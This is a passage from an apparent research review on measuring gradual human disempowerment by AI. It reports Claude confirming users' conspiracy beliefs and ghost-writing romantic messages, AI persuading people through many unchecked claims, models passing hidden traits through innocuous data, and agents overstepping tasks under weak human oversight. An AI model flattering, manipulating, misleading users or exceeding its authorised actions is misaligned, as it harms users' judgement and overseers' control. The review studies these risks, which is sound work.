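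Companies already hold records that would make a better data series. Most limit how much each employee may spend without a second signature, and their payment systems log who approved what. An auditor could use these records to report the number and total value of payments that AI systems approved without a person's involvement. Both figures are needed because if an AI system approves 950 of a company's 1,000 payments, but the other 50 make up 90% of the money, people still control most of the spending. Regulators would probably have to require such reports, since companies gain little from publishing them.

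Employment and company registers would not record much of this delegation. Korinek notes that current law requires company officers, like judges and politicians, to be human. He expects many doctors, lawyers and consultants to become a "human veneer" who pass on an AI system's conclusions because their clients trust a person more. Korinek and Suh found that wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything, if a society reserves enough jobs for people. Wage growth would then reflect the law rather than a need for human work.

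Nobody has settled which industries to count as AI-heavy and which as human-centred when measuring how wealth is divided between them, and most large industries would fit in both.

### What governments disclose about their own use of AI

Several governments publish lists of the algorithms they use. American federal agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, which grew from about 700 in 2023 to more than 1,700 in 2024, partly because reporting improved. Britain's transparency standard for algorithmic tools became mandatory for central government departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. The Netherlands opened a public register in late 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a risk-scoring model.

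These registers leave out the uses that matter most to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The American inventory excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The European Union's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, but the entries on policing and migration will be in a non-public section. An official's use of a general chatbot to draft a policy paper will probably not appear in any register. Each system also usually gets one entry, however many decisions it affects, so a tool that sorts one office's post counts the same as one that screens every benefit claim in the country.

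Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why the number of systems is a poor guide. In the late 2010s the welfare agency used a computer instead of staff to find people who had claimed too much. The computer took each person's yearly income from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and lived on benefits in the second half appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the agency demanded repayment. The scheme was unlawful, and the government eventually agreed to repay or cancel more than A$1.7 billion. A register of algorithms would have listed it as a single entry, and a register of AI might have left it out because the method was simple arithmetic.

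Appeals would have given an earlier warning. Members of a tribunal rejected such debts as early as 2017, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions and the scheme continued. A government could come close to measuring human influence by publishing how many automated decisions people appeal and how many of those appeals succeed. A steady success rate would support the drift claim if appeals also became slower and rarer. Robodebt supports the claim only in part, because a court challenge and public pressure ended the scheme within a few years.

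Researchers know about AI use in courts and legislatures mostly from cases that somebody disclosed. A judge in Colombia mentioned in a 2023 ruling that he had consulted ChatGPT. The same year, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters, and its sponsor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. A researcher reading the ordinance would have found nothing unusual. Judges in several countries have caught lawyers citing cases that AI had invented, but a count of these incidents measures only careless use of AI.

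Some police records are better. For each deployment of live facial recognition, London's Metropolitan Police publishes how many faces the cameras scan, how many alerts they produce and how many arrests follow. These figures show how widely the force uses the system and how often it is wrong, but not whether officers would have looked for the same people without it.

Outsiders know least about the armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes an American programme to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services, including nuclear command and communications. AI organises and analyses the incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the Defense Department develop a framework to guide its investments in the programme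 and measure its progress. That framework would measure how quickly the military integrates these systems. To measure human influence, it would also have to record how long commanders have to consider a recommendation and what happens when they reject it.

### How much does the state still need its taxpayers?

Taxes link the economic and government indicators, because a government depends on its workers partly for the taxes on their pay. In the United States, payroll taxes bring in roughly a third of federal revenue and the individual income tax about half, although the income tax also falls on dividends and capital gains. Anyone can track these shares from year to year.

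Irwin and colleagues borrow a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government could raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here 1 − α is labour's share of income, and ε reflects how strongly the taxable base shrinks when tax rates rise. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5% of GDP when labour's share is 60%, and 23% when it is 30%. The maximum falls more slowly than labour's share, so a government could respond to a shrinking wage bill by raising tax rates, and depend on its workers for longer than labour's share alone would suggest. It could also switch to taxing AI companies, and the proportion of revenue that comes from wages would then fall sooner. That proportion is a better indicator than labour's share because it measures what the government relies on.

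### Is the complexity of legislation a good proxy?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of laws as a proxy for whether people can understand them. No agency maintains a standard measure of this over time, though researchers can count pages, words or cross-references. Such counts rose for decades without AI. The US Code of Federal Regulations, for example, grew from about 10,000 pages in 1950 to more than 180,000. A further rise would therefore be little evidence that AI was the cause unless it were clearly faster than before.

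Length is also a poor guide to difficulty, because a long law may define its terms and give examples, while a short one may leave its meaning to the courts. *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) reports an experiment with contracts in which awkward sentences gave readers more trouble than technical ideas did. AI could easily rewrite such sentences. A legislature might then pass simple, readable laws designed entirely by AI systems, and the complexity score would improve while people's influence over the law declined.

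Testing directly whether people understand the law would work better. Researchers could give a sample of citizens a realistic legal question, such as whether a tenant can refuse a rent increase, let them read the relevant law without AI, and record how many answered correctly. Repeating the test every few years with comparable laws would show whether people were losing the ability to understand the laws they live under, but not whether they could change those laws.

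For that, researchers would need to know whether policy follows public opinion. Gilens and Page's data, which end in 2002, are a model for a series that tracks this. Extending them to the present would mean matching thousands of survey questions to what the government later did, which is slow but needs no cooperation from the government. Combined with the economic series, a version covering several countries with different levels of AI use could also test the coupling claim, which no indicator in the table does by itself.

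| Indicator | Latest value | Claim it bears on | AI use or human influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of business output, US | 53.0%, third quarter of 2026 | Displacement | Human influence, indirectly |
| Pay and benefits as a share of gross income, US | 49.6%, third quarter of 2026 | Displacement | Human influence, indirectly |
| Pay and benefits as a share of net income, US | 68.3%, second quarter of 2026 | Displacement | Human influence, indirectly |
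| Real hourly compensation, US | Up 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | Displacement, weakly | Human influence, indirectly |
| AI share of GDP | No series | Displacement | AI use |
| Firms using AI, US Census survey | 22%, mid-2026 | Displacement, weakly | AI use |
| Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, US | 19% below peers, August 2026 update | Displacement, irreversibility | Human influence, indirectly |
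| Research that Claude "leads" at Anthropic | 26%, August 2026 | Displacement | AI use |
| Corporate decisions and spending delegated to AI | No public series | Displacement | AI use |
| Wealth of AI-heavy and human-centred industries | No series | Displacement | Neither clearly |
| Payroll taxes as a share of federal revenue, US | Roughly a third | Displacement | Human influence, indirectly |
| Registers of government algorithms | Lists of systems, with no count of decisions | Displacement | AI use |
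| Successful appeals against automated decisions | No general series | Drift | Human influence |
| AI in military command | No public measure | Displacement | AI use |
| Complexity of legislation | No agreed series | Drift | Neither reliably |
| Whether policy follows majority opinion, US | Data for 1981 to 2002 | Drift | Human influence |

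## Are people handing their judgement and culture to AI?

A government could faithfully follow majority opinion while AI systems shaped that opinion, and none of the economic or government indicators would show the loss of human influence. Researchers therefore also need to know how much people let AI decide what is true, what is right and what to do, and how much of culture AI now makes and spreads.

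### What Claude's users delegate

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct empirical follow-up to the 2025 paper. It comes from Anthropic and was supervised by Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper. The study analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025, looking for situational disempowerment. It defines this as the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, if someone were deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest, an AI system could convince them that the forest is scrubland, press them to rank jobs above wildlife against their own values, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their view.

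A transcript seldom reveals what a user's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A user who asks Claude whether she is a good person gives it an opportunity to replace her judgement, whether or not it does so. Doctors have a similar power over patients, which is one reason medical ethics puts so much weight on patients' autonomy. The analysis had four steps:

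1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and passed on about 7% of the total.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential: distorted beliefs, delegated moral judgements and delegated actions. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely, such as emotional attachment to the AI.
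3. Where the potential was at least moderate, Opus looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written.
4. Software grouped short descriptions of the conversations, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's transcripts.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use.

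In the worst cases, Claude told users that their suspicions of a conspiracy were "CONFIRMED", or wrote dozens of romantic messages for them, with instructions on when to send them. It often agreed with what users already believed and seldom invented falsehoods.

The researchers checked Opus's ratings against human labels on 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. The two agreed exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Severe cases are too rare for this check to show how accurate their measured rates are. If the classifiers wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

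Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Although personal topics became more common, the share also rose within those topics, so the change in topics does not fully explain the rise. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. As models improve, users have fewer basic failures to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger part of the sample.

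Users tend to rate potentially disempowering conversations favourably, and they did so even when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. This complicates the dependence claim, because Anthropic needs its users' approval and, on this evidence, some users approve of conversations that leave them worse informed.

The researchers also tested whether such approval affects training. They used a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like and helps to steer what an AI system learns. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering answers. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. Training of this kind apparently does not push Claude strongly towards such answers, but it doesn't discourage them either.

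### Why situational disempowerment is not gradual disempowerment

By this definition, a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his values is situationally empowered, although he has almost no influence. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural, because it narrows what people can do. They note that it could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

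The suggested link is competition. Before AI competes with people on its own, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects the AI's values more than those of their human members, economically and culturally important work would move away from human values even though every team still included a person.

A study of one company's users cannot establish this. Other assistants behave differently and attract different people, and the study covered single conversations, not what users did over the following months. It also did not compare the AI's advice with what these users would otherwise have taken from friends, websites or horoscopes, some of which would have been worse. The data show how some people use AI and reveal an incentive that could make AI products worse. Most importantly, they do not cover institutions,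 so they cannot show employers or governments serving people less.

### Do people lose skills when they rely on AI?

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on fractions and reading comprehension, with 1,222 people recruited online. One group could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems and the other could not. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. Anyone could skip a problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

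| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers, so more of them stayed in. In the second experiment, the researchers instead decided whom to drop using a short test that everyone took alone beforehand. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (about a fifth of a standard deviation), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

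How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, so the gap may reflect existing differences between them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who requested AI help did worse once it was gone, but how much independent reasoning they kept doing predicted their later skill better than how often they asked for help.

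These experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards. The AI group may have done worse because they had practised less, or because they were annoyed at losing the help. Longer studies found similar effects but have their own weaknesses. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Those who had practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group in a later exam without it, while a version that gave hints largely avoided this harm. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI access averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the rest.

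The most worrying result comes from experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help detect growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews this research, including an experiment that found neither lost skill nor learning after AI help, and concludes that it does not yet establish durable skill loss. To show that skill loss lasts, researchers would have to retest people after weeks without AI and see whether the gap remained.

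Liu and colleagues present their results as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues would disagree about most lost abilities, since on their account a person who owns a satellite navigator isn't disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars. They seem right about skill with fractions. Lost persistence is a better candidate for disempowerment, because someone who gives up sooner on a hard problem might also give up sooner on an appeal against an automated decision, though nobody has tested this. Lost skill is more relevant to the irreversibility claim, since a clinic whose doctors have become worse at working without AI would find it harder to stop using it.

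### Do people still check the AI's work?

People can keep a skill but stop using it. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it is unclear how many of these errors the radiologists would have made alone.

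In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from ChatGPT on six cases. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The errors apparently lowered their scores even though all the doctors had taken a course on using AI.

These results show that wrong advice misleads people, but they don't show whether people check advice less than they used to. An organisation could find out by repeating a test with planted errors every year.

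### Do the models support their users' judgement?

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that they think support human agency, with 500 invented requests for each behaviour. In one request, a student wants to work out why adding variables lowers a statistical score and asks the model not to explain it directly. OpenAI's o3 scores each reply, starting from ten points and subtracting seven if the reply gives the solution away and four if it asks no guiding questions.

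| Behaviour | Average score | Differences between models |
|---|---|---|
| Asks clarifying questions | 24% | Four of the newest scored 62–81%, while 12 older models scored below 10% |
| Avoids changing the user's values | 42% | Meta's averaged 56%, Anthropic's 25% |
| Corrects misinformation | 40% | xAI's averaged 51% |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 39% | Anthropic's averaged 60%, xAI's 18% |
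| Encourages learning | 34% | Claude 4.1 Opus scored 62%, GPT-5 43% |
| Keeps social boundaries | 33% | Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 94%, Claude 4 Sonnet 13% |

Some of these scores depend on contestable values. A model loses points if it agrees to be a lonely user's companion, though some people would see agreeing as respecting the user's choice. The tests on values used odd examples, such as a person who cares more about palindromes than money, so they are weak evidence of how models handle politics or religion. People also disagreed about what supports agency. When 468 people scored 900 of the replies, o3's scores agreed moderately well with their average, and better than individual people's scores did. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against developers using the scores as a target.

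The decline in social boundaries from the Claude 3.5 to the Claude 4 models may be connected to the rise in disempowerment potential in rated Claude conversations. That rise was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released the first Claude 4 models. But it was spread over several months, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any one model.

The benchmark measures how models reply, not what happens to their users, but repeating it could test the drift claim on AI companies. Suppose a company comes to earn most of its revenue from businesses that run automated agents, and so needs its individual users less. If the drift claim is right, its consumer assistant will score worse than those of companies that still depend on subscriptions.

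### How much of culture does AI make?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideas have mostly had to suit people because they needed people to spread them. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) proposes an index of whether this still holds. It would combine the share of widely consumed works made mainly by people, the share of distribution decisions made by people, how much people talk to each other rather than to AI, and how diverse AI's output is compared with human work. Sahoo offers no data, and rough estimates exist only for the first component.

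The best-known figures on AI-written text come from two search-marketing companies and are more than a year old. Graphite classified about half of a sample of new English-language web articles from late 2024 as mostly AI-generated. Ahrefs found some AI text on 74% of 900,000 new web pages from April 2025, but only 2.5% were entirely AI text. The figures differ because most pages mix AI and human writing, and neither company could tell whether a person had supplied the ideas.

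The music streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that fully AI-generated tracks made up 34% of daily uploads but only about 0.5% of listening, and that most of that listening was fraudulent, with bots playing tracks to collect royalties. Sahoo sensibly weights works by the attention they receive, because a song nobody hears has little influence on culture. According to a widely quoted estimate, people had generated 15 billion images with AI by August 2023, but the estimate doesn't include how many of them anyone looked at.

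Software detects AI text better than it used to, but not equally well for everyone. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. Skilled readers can do much better. In a 2025 study by Jenna Russell and colleagues, five people who often used AI for writing took a majority vote on each of 300 articles and misjudged only one. Even a good detector overestimates the amount of AI text when such text is rare. If 2% of a newspaper's articles come from AI and the detector wrongly flags 4% of the rest, it will flag about 6% of all the articles.

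Researchers can avoid this problem by counting words across many texts instead of classifying each one. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues did this with biomedical abstracts, measuring how far the frequency of words such as "delves" in 2024 exceeded what earlier years predicted. They concluded that at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts had been written with some use of AI. Like the other figures, this one measures AI use, which does not necessarily reduce a person's influence. A scientist who has AI polish her English may gain influence because more people can read her work.

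### Does AI change what people write, say and believe?

AI suggestions affect what people write. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI assistant that favoured one side. People who had the assistant argued for the side it favoured more often, and their answers to a survey afterwards also leaned that way. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had been given ideas by AI, but those stories were also more similar to each other. In an experiment with Indian and American writers, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards American styles.

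Speech may be changing too. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed more than 700,000 hours of academic talks and podcasts and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. Some speakers were probably reading scripts written with AI's help. A few borrowed words hardly matter, but they show that people can pick up habits from a model and may not notice. Sahoo argues that cultural disempowerment conceals itself, so someone defending the warning could count even satisfied audiences as evidence for it. A fairer test would record people's values before they used AI heavily, persuade a random half to use it less, and compare how much each group's values had changed a year later.

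The strongest evidence on belief comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

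Compared with a neutral chat, randomly recruited people moved participants by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3, and AI models by about 13. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results, but limiting the AI to human speed and message length removed its lead over them. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were inaccurate.

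In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Conversations with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and conversations with canvassers by 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but people talk to AI often, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Campaigns would also find it harder to get voters to chat with a bot for 14 minutes than researchers did with paid participants.

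Hackenburg and colleagues expect that influence could go to whoever can afford the best models, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for, although cheap persuasion could also help small charities. In all these cases people would still choose the message, so this is evidence more about power concentrating among fewer people than about humanity losing power. It also bears on the coupling claim, because voters become a weaker check on AI companies if those companies can sway them cheaply.

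### Can ideas spread without people?

The cultural argument holds only if ideas can survive among AI systems without people passing them on. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested a simple version of this in 2025, with groups of 24 to 200 agents that ran on the same language model. In each round, two agents picked a letter from a short list and scored points if they chose the same one. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds and was not told that it belonged to a group. The whole group still settled on one letter, and groups often favoured certain letters even when individual agents had shown no preference. A large enough minority that always chose a different letter could convert the rest.

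Models can also pass traits to other models through text in which no reader would notice them. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect did not generally carry over between different underlying models.

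These experiments show that AI systems can develop and transmit habits that nobody chose, as the 2025 paper supposes. They don't show that such habits would harm anyone or persist if people were indifferent to them. A closer test would have groups of agents write stories for each other over many rounds while people judged samples. If people liked the stories less and less, but the agents' preferences kept moving in the same direction, that would resemble drift. Adding a few human writers to some groups would show how much their presence prevents it.

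### From individual reliance to collective influence

Widespread reliance on AI can leave a collective decision unchanged if individual errors cancel out, but errors that mostly favour one side can reverse it. Suppose 1,000 residents write to their council about a new road, with 540 against it and 460 in favour. AI drafts 300 of the letters, and 60 of those state the opposite of what the sender thinks. If the errors are equally likely on both sides, about 32 opponents and 28 supporters send the wrong message, and the council counts 536 against and 464 for. If all 60 errors turn opponents into supporters, it counts 480 against and 520 for, and builds a road that most of the residents oppose.

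So the errors have to lean in the same direction, which is more likely when millions of people use a few similar models. They also have to affect a decision that matters, and the institution has to act on the distorted message. The loss has to last too, which means the residents either don't notice or can't reverse the decision. None of the studies above traced all these steps.

| Evidence | Claim it bears on | What would connect it to drift |
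|---|---|---|
| Users approve of conversations that could disempower them | Dependence, as a complication | Assistants that get worse as companies need individual users less |
| People do worse after losing AI help | Irreversibility | People who have lost skills contest fewer decisions, and service declines |
| Wrong advice misleads doctors | Irreversibility, weakly | Clinics that stop correcting errors once their staff rarely catch them |
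| AI's share of articles, songs and abstracts | None directly, since it shows use | Audiences that can no longer change what producers make |
| AI persuades better than experts | Coupling | Voters who stop punishing governments for worse services |
| Agents form their own conventions | Drift, weakly | Conventions that persist although people dislike them |

A council could run the missing study during an ordinary consultation. It would offer a randomly chosen half of residents an AI assistant to help write their comments. A month later, an independent interviewer would ask all the residents, without AI, what they had wanted. Comparing the comments with the interviews would show whether the comments misstated residents' wishes in a consistent direction, and comparing both with the council's decision would show which it had followed. The same design would work for groups that deliberate with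 an AI mediator. To find out whether the loss lasted, the researchers would tell residents about any errors and record whether they got the decision changed.

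## Which interventions could be tried now, and how would we know they worked?

Proposals for preventing gradual disempowerment would either restrict what AI is allowed to do or expand what people can do. Most have not been implemented. The table lists the main ones and the claim each would weaken if it worked.

| Intervention | How it should help | Claim it addresses | Trials so far |
|---|---|---|---|
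| Human review of AI decisions | Someone can stop a bad decision | Drift | Several, with mixed results |
| Minimum human participation | People keep the votes and skills to block or replace AI | Displacement, irreversibility | None |
| Bans on decisions by AI alone | Employers still need a manager to dismiss someone | Displacement | None; California's law starts in July 2027 |
| Limits on AI ownership of assets | AI systems can't turn wealth into political influence | Coupling | None |
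| Taxes on AI use | Governments keep their revenue when wages shrink | Displacement, coupling | None |
| AI delegates | Everyone has a capable representative | Drift, coupling | Simulations |
| AI-assisted deliberation | Large groups can agree on what they want | Drift | Randomised experiments |
| Forecasting tools | People see a loss coming while they can still act | Irreversibility | Experiments on accuracy only |
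| AI that complements workers | Employers go on needing people | Displacement | Many on output, none on bargaining power |

### Do human overseers correct decisions or merely approve them?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of human oversight. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance. All three depend on people noticing mistakes. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warned that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes.

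The clearest figures on approval come from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests that Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, makes before running commands. That rate alone proves little, because most commands are harmless. But Anthropic also tested people with dangerous commands, and the programming blog Hyrax reports that they stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while an automatic classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic published these results when it made the classifier the default, so it had a reason to present human review as weak, and an independent repeat would be useful.

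Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, which suggests that people review more carefully when they have fewer, larger decisions. Having people write general rules in advance may not help, though. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who reviewed an agent's actions one by one approved 40% of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. People who had first written their own permission policy approved 67% of the overreaching actions that still reached them, perhaps because they assumed the policy had caught the bad ones. The policy group had only 16 people in the initial randomised sample.

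Overseers can also reject advice for bad reasons. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Germany and Italy chose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. Some worked alone, some had advice from an AI system that favoured men and Germans, and others had advice from one that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind of system they had.

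The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Without AI they had somewhat favoured women, and with the discriminatory system they favoured men. Yet they often departed from both systems' advice, choosing an applicant the AI rated clearly higher only about 55% of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more money. An inspector who counted overrides would have wrongly concluded that they were keeping the AI in check.

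Judges also often override algorithms' recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in courts, describes a trial in which judges who saw a risk tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. The review also reports that some judges do better than the algorithm, so requiring judges to follow it would make those judges do worse.

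The best evidence that oversight can work comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide within minutes which reported families to investigate. In a random subset of the trial's 4,681 cases, the teams could consult an algorithm that scored from 1 to 20 how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions but were free to ignore it.

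Children in the group with the algorithm had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families as before. The workers did not simply follow the scores. Their notes suggest the tool saved them from searching family histories and let them concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone, but they could not test this directly because letting it decide alone was legally and practically impossible.

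These social workers had information that the algorithm lacked, colleagues to argue with, and real authority. The programmers faced a long series of similar requests, most of them harmless. Those differences probably explain much of the gap in results, but nobody has varied them within one trial. Experience alone may not close the gap. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. They want the EU to require tests of human oversight.

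More such trials would need to take place in real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. Those tasks can miss cases where overseers end up doing all the work themselves, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes as a main concern in older research on automation. The overseers' decisions might then be good, but their employer would save nothing and would soon want to remove them.

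### Minimum human participation and California's firing law

Moon and Boudreaux suggest a minimum level of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. The EU's AI Act contains an early version. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, at least two people will have to confirm a match from remote facial recognition before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police work. Two people who look at the same screen and trust the same software could easily approve the same mistake. A minimum may do more good by keeping trained people in their jobs than by catching errors. Researchers could test that by comparing offices with and without a minimum, and measuring how well each could work during a week without AI.

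California has gone furthest in protecting a human role in decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. According to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision from the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the person can't, the employer may not use the system's output. For example, software might flag an employee as chronically absent when her file shows she was on protected leave. The employer must also tell the worker that it relied on such a system and name someone to contact.

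The law does not define "primarily", so an employer could avoid both the review and the notice by claiming that its managers only consulted the software. The reviewer also works for the employer and can confirm a score by looking at the same data that produced it.

The law applies across California from the same day, so researchers would need a comparison from outside the state. They could start with companies that have warehouses in both California and Nevada. The law would be working if California managers rejected clearly more of the software's proposed dismissals than Nevada managers did, and fewer dismissed workers later won their cases. If California managers confirmed nearly all of the proposals, as Nevada managers did, the law would have added only a formal sign-off.

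A companion law may produce better data on displacement. From January 2027, California employers must state in mass layoff notices when AI or other automation was a substantial cause, and which jobs it replaced. The state will publish summaries, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. New York added a similar question to its layoff forms in 2025, and reportedly no employer answered yes for at least the first few months. AI may have caused few layoffs, or employers may have preferred not to admit it.

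### Limits on ownership and taxes on AI use

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. AI systems cannot now own property in their own name, but the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law would let a person set up a company, put an algorithm in charge of it and then leave. A restriction would be meant to prevent wealth that no person can direct from building up and being used to fund lobbying or media.

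Medieval England tried a similar ban in 1279, when Edward I prohibited transfers of land to the Church. Because the Church could not die or marry, land it acquired seldom came back on the market, and lords lost the payments they collected when a landholder died. The Crown soon began selling licences that allowed the transfers, and donors gave land to trustees who held it for the Church's benefit, until a 1391 law restricted that too. A ban on AIs owning property would face the same two problems, because governments could earn money from exceptions and human trustees could hold property on an AI's behalf.

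Taxes on AI use would be easier to enforce. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a percentage added to what customers pay for the text a model processes. If the tax is 10% and a customer's use costs $1, the government receives 10 cents. Cloud companies that run the models would check the number of tokens in three stages:

1. They estimate the count from outside, using the model's inputs and outputs.
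2. If that fails, they apply a standard rate for that type of model.
3. If that also fails, they inspect the model's internal workings.

The country where people use the AI would collect the money, so countries without AI companies would also benefit. People who run models on their own computers would escape the checks, and Irwin and colleagues leave this problem for further research.

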